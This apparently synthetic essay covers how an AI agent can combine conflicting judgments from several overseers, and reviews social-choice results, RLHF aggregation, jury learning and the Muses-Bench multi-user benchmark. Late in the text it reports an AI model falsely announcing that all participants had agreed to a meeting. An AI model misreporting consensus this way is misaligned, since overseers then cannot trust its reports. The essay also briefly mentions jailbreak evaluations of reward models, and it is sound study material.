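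The table is enough to prove this for three people. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters. Two people accept "storm", two accept "weak", two accept "not both" and one accepts "both". If two supporters are enough, the group accepts "storm", "weak" and "not both", which contradict each other. If two aren't enough, the group rejects "not both", so it must accept "both" by completeness. But "both" implies "storm", which the group has rejected because it also has only two supporters.

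Any usable rule must therefore violate one of the requirements. The group can let one person decide, which violates anonymity. It can require a larger majority, but with three linked propositions the majority must exceed two-thirds to guarantee consistency. All three overseers would then have to agree, so at the dam the agent would get no answer to any of the questions. Or the group can vote only on the premises, which violates systematicity.

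Voting on the premises is the most attractive of these for an agent that worries about missing a disaster. Suppose each overseer is right about each premise 75% of the time and all errors are independent. When a storm is coming and the dam is weak, voting on the premises opens the gate 71% of the time, compared with 59% for voting on the conclusion. When a storm is coming but the dam is sound, voting on the conclusion correctly keeps the gate shut 91% of the time, compared with 87% for voting on the premises.

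Using probabilities instead of yes or no removes the contradiction, but the agent still has to choose whether to average the overseers' conclusions or their premises. Suppose each yes in the table means 90%, each no means 10%, and everyone considers the storm and the state of the dam unrelated. The overseers then put the chance of a storm and a weak dam together at 81%, 9% and 9%, which average 33%. Averaging the premises first gives 63% for each, and multiplying these gives 40%. The second figure is better here, because the first treats storms and weak dams as less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated, only because different overseers doubt different premises. Both figures are above the 25% threshold from the original dam example, although two of the three overseers said no.

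### Why beliefs and values can't be pooled under full unanimity

To avoid spurious unanimity, an agent could combine everyone's beliefs into one set of probabilities and everyone's values into one scale, then choose the option with the highest expected value. But this choice can contradict a unanimous preference, as in the forked canal example, and better formulas for combining beliefs and values don't prevent that.

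In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered rules that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and the group's values only from its members' values. They required a rule to keep any belief that all members share and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. The only such rules that meet both requirements copy one member's beliefs.

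Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) reaches similar results for an observer who maximizes expected value and respects unanimous preferences. Under the weaker versions of the Pareto principle and some technical conditions, the observer has to copy one person's beliefs or one person's values. A stronger version also requires the observer to prefer an option if some people prefer it and the rest are indifferent. No observer can satisfy that version unless the people have identical beliefs or identical values. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a much broader class of preferences.

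The canal shows why. Let w be the weight on A's values, 1 − w the weight on B's, p the combined chance of north and c the cost to each person. The combined value of opening the gate is

(2w − 1)(2p − 1) − c

By their own beliefs, A and B each expect 0.8 − c, so both say yes at any cost below 0.8. The agent can respect all of these yeses only if the product (2w − 1)(2p − 1) is at least 0.8. Both overseers put the chance of north between 10% and 90%. If p stays in that range, 2p − 1 lies between −0.8 and 0.8, and the product reaches 0.8 only when w = 1 and p = 90% or when w = 0 and p = 10%, so the agent has to adopt either A's whole view or B's.

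The reason is that a compromise on both beliefs and values weakens the case for opening the gate in two ways. A and B are each enthusiastic because they are confident that opening it will bring about the result they want. When the agent mixes their beliefs, neither result looks likely, and when it mixes their values, neither looks worth much.

### Respecting unanimity only in some cases

Gilboa and colleagues reply that the impossibility comes from applying the Pareto principle too broadly. They apply it only to options where everyone agrees on the probability of each possible result. A and B disagree about where the water will go, so their agreement doesn't bind the agent. If both wanted to toss a fair coin to decide which of them gets the water, that agreement would bind it.

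Under this restriction the impossibility disappears. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the group's probabilities must be a linear combination of its members' probabilities, and likewise for its values. Further conditions rule out negative weights or giving one person all the weight. The restriction is quite natural, but later work has found three problems with it.

People may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the others know. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this problem complementary ignorance. In an earlier example from Mongin, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn with few white balls, say one in ten. Both draw white. Asked how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even, each reasons that the other probably drew black, and answers 10%. Any average of the two answers is also 10%. But an observer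 who knows the set-up can work out from these answers that both balls are white, so the total is certainly even.

The probability that overseers agree on may be spurious. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) gives an example in which everyone is confident that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some believe that government advisers said it would and were telling the truth, while others believe that the advisers denied it and were wrong.

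Averaging also makes the decision depend on whether new information arrives before or after the averaging. Dietrich gives two duellists different values and beliefs. Their averaged values favour a duel only if the first man's chance of winning is above 80%. Both then learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. If the group averages their beliefs and then updates on the news, the first man's chance is 83%, and the duel goes ahead. If each man updates before the group averages, the chance is 72%, and there is no duel. Dietrich proves that, under a still weaker unanimity condition and a continuity requirement, the group avoids such inconsistencies only if it pools beliefs geometrically and values linearly. An agent that has already averaged its overseers' answers when a new gauge reading arrives should therefore ask them again or pool their beliefs geometrically.

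Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that a single theorem shouldn't determine both a group's beliefs and its values. They treat the choice of beliefs as a question about evidence, where the best method varies with the situation, and the choice of values as a question of ethics. Their conditions make the group's values a weighted sum of individual values but don't restrict its beliefs. This is the most useful of the replies for an agent, because the agent can use track records and discussion to judge the facts without applying them to the values.

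### Asking for probabilities and values separately

The agent can ask each overseer how likely each outcome is and, separately, how good or bad it would be. It pools only the probabilities, using whatever method suits the evidence. It then works out what each overseer should want, given the pooled probabilities and that overseer's own ratings of the outcomes, and shows everyone these conclusions along with the individual answers.

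At the canal, the agent would report that A expects the water to go north and B expects it to go south, and that at 50% each stands to lose 0.1. The overseers couldn't have learned this from two yeses. Perhaps A saw the sluice last month and B was guessing. If B accepts her evidence, he will change his answer to no, and they will both see the conflict over who gets the water that their agreement had hidden. The agent can't resolve that conflict.

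Showing overseers each other's answers also helps with complementary ignorance. Mongin points out that if the two people at the urn hear each other's first answers, each can infer that the other drew a white ball, and both will correct themselves.

The agent can sometimes skip most of this. Dietrich mentions a principle that Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed in 2014, under which a unanimous preference should be respected if some single belief could justify it for everyone. Suppose all three overseers want to open the main gate. The first puts the chance of an overflow at 30% and would open the gate at any chance above 25%. The second puts it at 50% and would open above 40%, and the third puts it at 60% and would open above 35%. Any probability above 40% would justify opening the gate for all three, and their average is 47%, so their disagreement about the number doesn't matter.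 At the canal, no single probability could justify the shared preference for everyone.

The agent should be equally careful with questions that ask only for objections. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. It would give Ann a payoff of 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. Both think the chance of the first state could be anything from 20% to 80%. Neither can rule out the reform, because Ann would gain 10 on average if the chance were 80%, and Bob would if it were 20%. Yet the average of their two payoffs is −20 in either state. An agent that asked "Is anyone sure that we shouldn't do this?" would hear no twice and might take it for permission. Ann and Bob share the same range of beliefs, so comparing their probabilities wouldn't reveal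 the problem, and the agent has to compare their values as well.

### Questions that mix facts and values

The procedure works only as well as the agent separates the two kinds of question, and many ordinary words combine them. In List and Pettit's workplace example, "Would the device work?" is mostly factual, but "Is the danger serious?" and "Is the loss bearable?" also ask how much risk or hardship is acceptable. "Is the dam weak?" has the same problem. The engineer and the official may both think the wall has a 2% chance of giving way, but only the official might call that weak. The agent should instead ask for the chance that the wall gives way at a stated water level.

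Values can also depend on hidden beliefs. A may rate water in the south at −1 because she thinks it will carry salt onto the fields there, and B may know that this is false. Mongin notes other philosophers' criticism that what decision theory treats as a final consequence is really a bundle of further uncertain consequences. The agent can ask why each result is good or bad, but it could go on asking forever. It can reasonably stop when the overseers describe the result in the same way and still rate it differently.

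Inferring beliefs and values from people's choices is no easier. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* discusses cases where the value of a result depends on the state of the world, as the value of money may depend on whether one is alive to spend it. Suppose the official will pay 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the dam overflows. He may think the chance is 20%, or he may think it is 10% and expect a dollar to be worth twice as much to him after a flood. The agent can infer only the product of the two numbers from his choice. It can avoid this problem by asking him for the probability directly, but then it has to rely on his word.

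Finally, people can agree for opposite reasons without disagreeing about any fact. In a second version of Mongin's bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and puts up with the second, and the other group does the opposite. Pooling probabilities can't detect this, because everyone's probabilities are the same. Mongin thinks this agreement shouldn't influence an observer either. That seems too strong for an agent acting on people's instructions. Both groups know what they will get and prefer it to the alternative, as the parties to most compromises do, and no new information about the bridge would make either group regret it.

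### When the calculation contradicts every overseer

The obvious objection is that the agent kept the gate shut after both people it asked said yes. If an agent may set aside a unanimous instruction because it disapproves of the reasons, its overseers don't have much control over it. The agent's figures may also be wrong. The 50% at the canal comes from giving equal weight to two people, at least one of whom is badly mistaken, and it isn't evidence about the sluice.

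The theory doesn't support an outright refusal. Gilboa and colleagues say they don't argue against the duel, only against using the duellists' agreement to justify it. Mongin also separates the Pareto principle, which concerns preferences, from democratic sovereignty, the idea that what citizens decide together is legitimate because they decided it. Voters may unanimously elect a candidate whom many of them don't prefer, and the result is still legitimate.

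The same distinction applies to overseers. If the agent asks for advice because it is unsure what would be good, two yeses that rest on incompatible beliefs are poor advice. But if the overseers have the authority to decide and have decided, their yes is an instruction. The agent should then show them the conflict and ask whether the instruction stands, but it shouldn't replace their decision with its own calculation. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses another reason to reject a unanimous view, which is that the decision maker doubts the competence of all the experts. An agent should be even more reluctant to act alone for that reason, since it could use such doubt to dismiss any instruction.

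If A and B see each other's answers and still both say yes, each convinced that the other is wrong, they are knowingly making a bet. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that a machine built for two such people must treat their agreement as a bet to avoid missing an improvement that both expect. It would judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and later give more priority to whoever predicted better. If A and B started with equal priority and the water went north, A's priority would become nine times B's, because she had given that result a 90% chance and he had given it 10%. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) likens this to settling a bet.

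That is a fair way to treat two people who are risking their own water. It is much harder to defend if the canal runs through other people's villages, where one village will flood because both officials were overconfident. In that case, the agent should take the matter to someone responsible for both villages before it opens the gate.

Going back to the overseers takes time, which the agent may not have during a storm. Keeping the gate shut isn't always the safe choice. In the storm and weak dam case, two of the three overseers said no, although the pooled chance of disaster was above the threshold for opening. The overseers should therefore agree in advance whether the agent, when it can't reach them again, is to follow their votes on the conclusion or their probabilities for the premises. Agreeing is easier before anyone knows which rule would favour their side.

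## When people rate an AI's answers by different values

The overseers at the canal can compare their answers and find out that they disagree, but people who rate answers to train an AI assistant usually can't compare their ratings. They work separately, and a program combines their choices into a single score for each answer before anyone checks for disagreement.

### How many people's choices become one score

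The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People see a question and two answers that an AI has written, and pick the better answer.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a number. Training adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices as well as possible, using the same noisy-choice formula as Active Teacher Selection.
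3. The developer trains the AI to write answers that get high numbers.

The reward model receives the question and the answers but not the identity of the person who chose, so it treats all the choices as if they came from one person who sometimes makes mistakes. This assumption was doubtful from the start, since people in early projects disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

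Much of this disagreement is about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined samples from two datasets and found that people often disagreed about how long an answer should be and how it should be formatted. But they also disagreed about whether the AI should have refused to answer, which can be a disagreement about what an AI ought to do.

### Why training picks the compromise

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's values. They prove that a reward model trained on such choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

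*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. When the scores fit the choices as well as possible, each answer's predicted average share of wins equals its actual share. If the prediction were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit. All the answers face the same opponents, so an answer with a larger average share must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real training only approximates the rule.

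Suppose 55 people rank three answers, from best to worst, as a, b, c, and 45 rank them as b, c, a. The developer compares each pair equally often. Answer a wins 55% of its comparisons with b and 55% with c, so its Borda count, the average of the two, is 55%. Answer b wins 45% against a and 100% against c, so its Borda count is 72.5%. Answer c's is 22.5%. Training therefore gives b the highest score, although 55% of people prefer a to both other answers.

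The best-fitting scores are 0.53 for b, 0 for a and −0.99 for c. (Only the gaps between them matter.)

| Comparison | People who choose the first answer | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 55% | 37% |
| a or c | 55% | 73% |
| b or c | 100% | 82% |

The scores reproduce every answer's average but mispredict every comparison between answers. For example, they imply that 63% of people prefer b to a, when 55% prefer a. Nobody could tell from the scores or the winner that people were split, because a hundred people with the same mild preferences, who wavered as often as the last column implies, would produce the same scores.

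Answer b is a reasonable choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers, although critics say this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions another known fault, that Borda can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head, as happens with a here. A group could weigh these points and adopt Borda, but in ordinary training nobody weighs them, because the rule is already built into the formula.

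The winner also depends on which answers the developer compares. If a and b are equally common in the data, b beats a only if c makes up more than 10% of the answers, even though nobody ranks c first.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for such reversals in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They estimated how much each political group favoured each option, then varied how often each option was compared with the others. Varying this could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. Most rankings were stable, but the surveys offered a fixed list of options. An AI can write any number of near-copies of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of copies can affect the scores.

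Developers can switch to a different voting rule without meaning to. Many take a majority vote on each pair of answers, then train only on the winners. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, answer a wins both of its contests, so the same hundred people would get a instead of b.

### What anonymous choices leave out

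The mismatch in the table is an instance of a more general result. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single noisy-choice model can't represent some mixed populations, even if such a model describes each member perfectly. In the model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their scores. For any three answers a, b and c, the differences between a and b, b and c, and c and a add up to zero, so the log-odds must too. The log-odds for a mixed population may not add up to zero, and then no single set of scores can fit them.

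This is hard to use as a warning sign. In the numerical example Shirali and colleagues suggest, the log-odds differ from zero by only 0.03, which a developer could easily overlook in real data. If there are only two answers, a single gap between them can match any split exactly.

Anonymous choices also give little information about how much each person has at stake. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people slightly prefer the second of two answers, valuing it at 1 and the first at 0.5. The other 10% find the second answer offensive and value it at −10. The first answer has the higher average value, 0.5 against −0.1, but the second wins 56.0% of comparisons, so training favours it.

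Now suppose the offended people had valued the second answer at −3. Its average would be 0.6, making it the better answer by average value, but its share of wins would rise only to 56.3%. Siththaranjan et al. and Shirali et al. both prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the assistant mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but could leave poorer students unable to afford college. Giving strong preferences more weight would help these students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences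 could also be dangerous.

### Scores that are distributions

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model give each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. One version estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts that people will choose a over b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, the categorical one, divides the scale into steps and estimates the chance of each.

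The categorical version can represent the 55 and the 45 exactly. If a has a 55% chance of scoring 3 and a 45% chance of scoring 0, while b always scores 2 and c always scores 1, then a beats each of the others 55% of the time and b always beats c. A developer can see from the scores that people are divided about a.

To test the idea, the researchers used a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They didn't tell the reward model which standard applied. With means and standard deviations, r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain, was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower r² for the combined data showed that it mixed different standards.

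They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an AI into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25% of cases. The categorical version did so in 32% of cases when the researchers compared answers in the normal way. When they judged each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution, the rate fell to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

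The improvement therefore came from the cautious rule, which the distributions made possible. Using that rule is a choice about values, because it lets the strictest standard block an answer. This makes sense for instructions on how to hurt someone, but less sense when a few people object strongly to an answer that is accurate and useful to everyone else.

A more basic limitation is that the distributions still come from anonymous choices. The comparisons split evenly if half the raters firmly prefer a and half firmly prefer b, but also if nobody cares, so two wide distributions and two identical fixed scores fit equally well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough quality labels, such as good, normal or bad, from other AI models. These labels give the scores a fixed reference point, but they also bring in the other models' standards.

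More recent reward models can describe a split in more detail. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that people's ratings of the same answer often form separate clusters instead of scattering around an average. The distributions from its model more often had several peaks where people disagreed more, which is good evidence that the peaks reflect real disagreement.

However, detecting a split doesn't settle how to respond to it. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that distributional preference learning was designed to find hidden context, not to give new users answers that suit them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that a method can take account of diverse views during training and still select one answer for everybody.

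### Keeping track of who chose what

An easy improvement is to record which choices came from the same person, under a code name if necessary. If a developer also repeats some questions, as the agent could with the pasture releases, they can tell whether an even split comes from raters who change their answers or from two groups that consistently disagree. Shirali and colleagues show that standard methods can't use anonymous data to estimate how much people's preferences vary, but that pairs of choices by the same person allow an approximate estimate.

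A developer can also learn the average value if every kind of rater judges the same pair of answers and the developer uses only the cases where they all agree. In those cases, the odds that everyone chooses the second answer rather than the first are the product of the individual raters' odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the differences in value that each rater sees between the two answers, so a rater with a strong objection has a large effect.

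Shirali and colleagues tested this with three kinds of simulated rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on the unanimous choices agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. But the researchers sampled the raters' choices repeatedly until all three agreed, which would take many more answers from real people. The method also infers how much people care from how consistently they choose, so someone who always picks the shorter answer but hardly minds either way would count as caring intensely.

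An agent with a few overseers can already match each answer to the overseer who gave it, and it loses that information only if it pools the answers too early.

### Choosing the jury openly

If people's values differ, whoever selects the raters influences the result. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that selection explicit. Its example is a program that decides whether online comments are toxic. The dataset has 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

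The program learns to predict how each rater would respond to a comment, instead of learning one rating per comment. A website's staff then describe who should fill the twelve seats of a jury, for example by gender, race or political views. The program picks matching people from the dataset, predicts their ratings of a new comment and averages them. It repeats this with other people who match the description and reports the median of the averages.

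Suppose one group would rate a comment 0.5 and another would rate it 2. If the stricter group has five of the twelve jury seats, the average is 1.125 and the comment counts as toxic, but with three seats the average falls to 0.875 and it doesn't. The program can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, which shows people how much the decision depends on who is included.

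Predicting each person's rating worked much better than predicting one rating for everyone. The average error fell from 0.90 to 0.61 points. For Black raters, whose ratings the standard program had predicted least accurately among the racial groups reported, it fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only people's group memberships reduced the average error to 0.81, less than a third of the full improvement. People in the same group evidently differ a good deal, so filling seats by group represents their opinions only roughly.

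Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original data and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard program's decisions, mostly on comments that were more contested than usual. The standard program was a different model, so some reversals may be due to more accurate predictions rather than different jurors. Running the jury program with the original mix of raters would separate the two effects.

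In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) applies the idea to an AI's own answers. Each juror is a small personal reward model, made by weighting a few shared scoring functions. The AI writes several different answers, the jurors rank them, and a stated voting rule determines the winner. When values change, the developer can add new jurors without retraining the whole system.

Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. This keeps an answer from losing because a near-copy split its votes. In the earlier example, suppose a second version of answer a is added, and a's 55 supporters split 28 to 27 between the two versions. Answer b would then have the most first choices, with 45, but instant runoff eliminates the weaker version of a, and the other version wins with 55.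 The jurors in Freedman's test were simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with values Freedman assigned. The test shows that the choice of jurors and voting rule can change the outcome considerably, but not how well the jurors would represent real people.

### What an agent can do with a split

An agent should first check whether one decision has to apply to everyone. If people disagree about how long an answer should be, each can get the length they prefer. But releasing water from a dam affects everyone downstream, so they have to share one decision.

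Suppose the hundred people live around the dam, and the options are to open the gate fully (a), open it partway (b) or keep it shut (c). They agree about the forecast and the likely damage, but 55 rank the options a, b, c and 45 rank them b, c, a.

**If the agent follows the majority**, it opens the gate fully. Each person gets one vote, and the agent doesn't have to guess how strongly anyone feels. But if the same groups disagree about a hundred similar decisions, the 55 will win all of them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a lottery in which one randomly chosen person's preferences decide. The 45 would get their way about 45 times in a hundred. A lottery may be fair for small decisions that come up every week, but it is a poor way to decide whether to flood someone's house.

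**Protect the worst-off group.** The agent picks the option under which the worst-off group does best. This would help the college applicants who need to hear about grants. Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons show only the gaps between the values a person gives the options, so they can't show who is worst off. Suppose one group values full opening at 3 and partial opening at 1, and the other values them at 2 and 4. The lowest value is 2 with full opening and 1 with partial opening, so the agent opens the gate fully. Adding 3 to both of the first group's values changes none of its choices, but the lowest values become 2 and 4, so the agent opens the gate partway. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's values avoids this problem.

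The agent can partly answer the objection by measuring gains and losses from a fixed starting point, such as what would happen if it did nothing. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure them from a random choice between two options. They show how to maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, and treat protection of the worst-off as a special case. A limit on harm seems the better rule for most agents, because strict protection of the worst-off would give up even a large benefit to ninety-nine people to spare the hundredth a slight loss. Someone still has to set the limit, and people will disagree about that too.

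**Acting only with broad consent.** In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask people which options they find acceptable as well as how they rank them. Rankings alone don't show which options people would accept. All hundred people might accept opening the gate partway, in which case that option passes at any threshold. But if the 55 who want it fully open think a partial opening would be useless, only the other 45 accept it. If only 55 accept full opening, no option passes at a threshold of 60%.

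Dong and colleagues also give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer a large enough share of the options to it. For a group of 45%, that share must be more than 55%. The 45 all prefer two of the three options (67%) to full opening, so they can block it if they all find it unacceptable. A group of 30% would need more than 70%, so it couldn't block full opening. This protection depends on which options are listed. If somebody adds a plan almost identical to full opening, the 45 can no longer block both versions, so the agent should let the people affected check the list before they vote.

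The main difficulty with requiring consent is that it can leave the agent with no permitted action. In a storm, the gate will be in some position whether or not anyone has agreed to it, so keeping it shut should require the same consent as opening it. If no option gets consent, the agent needs a named person to decide.

The agent can **report the split** by telling whoever has authority that 55 people want the gate fully open, 45 put this last, and nobody puts partial opening last. This takes little effort and may reveal a compromise that a vote on full opening alone would have missed. Gordon and colleagues reply that people who have to act on a disagreement usually need to know who disagrees and why, not just how many are on each side. A report should therefore include people's reasons and what each group stands to lose, though somebody still has to choose.

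**The agent can ask again.** *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, and some reflect no preference. The 55 may include people who picked full opening only because it came first on the form. Asking again in different words, and letting people say they don't mind, could change the count before the agent does anything drastic. But if people hold their views firmly, a third and fourth round will only wear them down. The agent should ask again when it has reason to doubt the answers, not simply to get everyone to agree.

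### Whether a stated rule is fairer

Gordon and colleagues argue that no program can satisfy everyone when people disagree about what is toxic, so designers have to choose whose judgment counts. Ordinary training also determines whose judgment counts, but without anyone stating it. Freedman argues that when the rule for deciding this is explicit, people can inspect, debate and change it.

This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to the training formula. Under that formula, whether the 45 or the 55 get their first choice can depend on how often the developer included an answer that nobody ranks first. The developer couldn't defend that rule, and the people who lost out would struggle to object to it because they wouldn't know about it.

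But stating a rule doesn't make it fair. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a website could fill its jury with racists, or use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try other juries, while holding the organization responsible for the result. A published rule can still be a pretext if somebody picks it after counting the votes. At the dam, anyone who wants the gate fully open could choose Copeland or instant runoff, and anyone who wants it partly open could choose Borda, since all three are respectable rules.

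As with votes on premises and conclusions, the overseers should therefore agree in advance on the rule, who may change it, and what limits on harm it must stay within. The agent should also record who wins and loses each decision, so that if the same 45 people lose ten in a row, they have good evidence when they ask for a different rule.

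## Assistants that take instructions from several people

The overseers at the dam had to agree on a rule for settling their disagreements. Many organizations already have such a rule because they rank people by authority. A manager's instruction overrides a trainee's, and an AI system that takes instructions from both has to apply that ranking correctly.

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 26 AI models take instructions from several people, using a set of tasks called Muses-Bench. Developers mostly train models on conversations with one user, and the interfaces in the test had no separate place for a second user. The researchers therefore put everyone's requests into a single user message and labelled each with a name.

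### What Muses-Bench measures

Yang and colleagues describe the assistant's job as choosing, from the actions the rules allow, the action a with the highest total of

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

Here Uᵢ(a) is how well action a serves person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The benchmark has three scenarios, and the researchers fixed the weights and rules for each beforehand.

In the first scenario, between 2 and 10 people make requests, and the higher-ranked person wins any conflict. For example, a chief executive wants to halt work on a new product, while an engineer wants to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. Giving the higher-ranked person a larger weight doesn't guarantee that they win every conflict. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the second and third person could together outweigh the first, but with 4, 2 and 1 they never could, as long as each request is either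 met or refused. One part of this test scores which requests the assistant accepts, and another measures execution accuracy, the share of the requests' conditions, such as a limit of 100 words, that its answer meets.

In the second scenario, the assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database. Some people are authorized to see it, and others try to get it by claiming permission they don't have or saying the matter is urgent. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized people who learn nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorized people who get what they asked for.

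In the third, the assistant arranges a meeting. Everyone has equal weight, but the time must suit all required attendees. In half the cases, people reveal some of their constraints only if the assistant asks.

| Score out of 100 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right requests | 96.9 | 89.0 | 69.5 |
| Execution, no conflict | 94.2 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| Execution, conflict | 86.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
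| Privacy | 99.9 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Utility | 60.4 | 92.9 | 72.8 |
| Meetings | 68.5 | 80.1 | 68.4 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest average of the 26 models. When requests conflicted, the share of unmet conditions rose from 5.8% to 13.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 5.8% to 8.8% for GLM-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked a secret, but it failed to help about 40% of the people entitled to the information. Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores are a better guide to where the difficulties lie than to what AI can do now.

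### Does conflict cause the errors?

The fall in execution accuracy suggests that models struggle when people want different things, but the requests in the conflict cases may also be harder to carry out. Yang and colleagues checked for this by giving four older models only one person's request. In the conflict cases, they kept the request of a person with the highest authority.

| Execution accuracy | Everyone's requests, no conflict | Everyone's requests, conflict | One request, from a no-conflict case | One request, from a conflict case |
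|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 73.6 | 87.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 49.7 | 61.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.2 |

GPT-5.2 loses 11 points when requests conflict, but it loses nearly 9 when it sees just one of the requests from those cases, so most of its decline probably comes from the requests being harder. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-30B handles the requests from conflict cases well when it sees them alone, so the conflict seems to cause its decline. It is unclear how much of the decline in GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 comes from the conflict, because they were not checked this way.

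The meetings give stronger evidence that keeping track of several people is hard in itself. In another test on the same four models, a single organizer spoke for all the participants and answered from their calendars. The success rate rose by 15 to 32 points, even though the constraints were identical.

Falsely reporting agreement is an especially relevant failure for an agent with several overseers. Llama 3 70B, an older model, proposed a meeting on Wednesday at 10:30 and then announced that everyone had agreed to it, although a required participant had replied that he couldn't come because of critical system maintenance. Overseers can check a poor average against the original answers, but an overseer who reads a false report of agreement has no reason to look at them.

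### A ranking of people isn't a ranking of their evidence

Muses-Bench tests whether a model follows a ranking it has been given. Yang and colleagues leave "general preference aggregation" to future work, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the ranking was right or how much each person's answer should count. They recommend that authority in real use come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and that people be able to contest an assistant's decisions.

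They also tested whether models can follow a ranking that contradicts job titles, such as one that puts an intern above a director. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell 6.7 points, apparently because it partly relied on the titles.

Suppose the official at the dam ranks above the engineer, who ranks above the hydrologist. If the agent used this ranking to estimate the chance of an overflow, it would take the official's 60% and ignore the jammed spillway and the river gauges. The official's rank may entitle him to decide whether to flood the farms, but the agent should still pool everyone's evidence about the overflow risk.

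### What AI companies' rules say

AI companies publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its adjustable ones, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and some weak defaults. Higher levels override lower ones. An instruction also lapses if it is "superseded by an instruction in a later message at the same level".

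Following the latest instruction works well when one person changes her mind, but less well when two people disagree. Suppose the engineer and the official are both users in the same conversation. If the engineer asks the agent at 9:00 to open the gate and the official asks it at 9:05 to close the gate, the agent follows the official because he spoke last. Each then has a reason to keep repeating his request.

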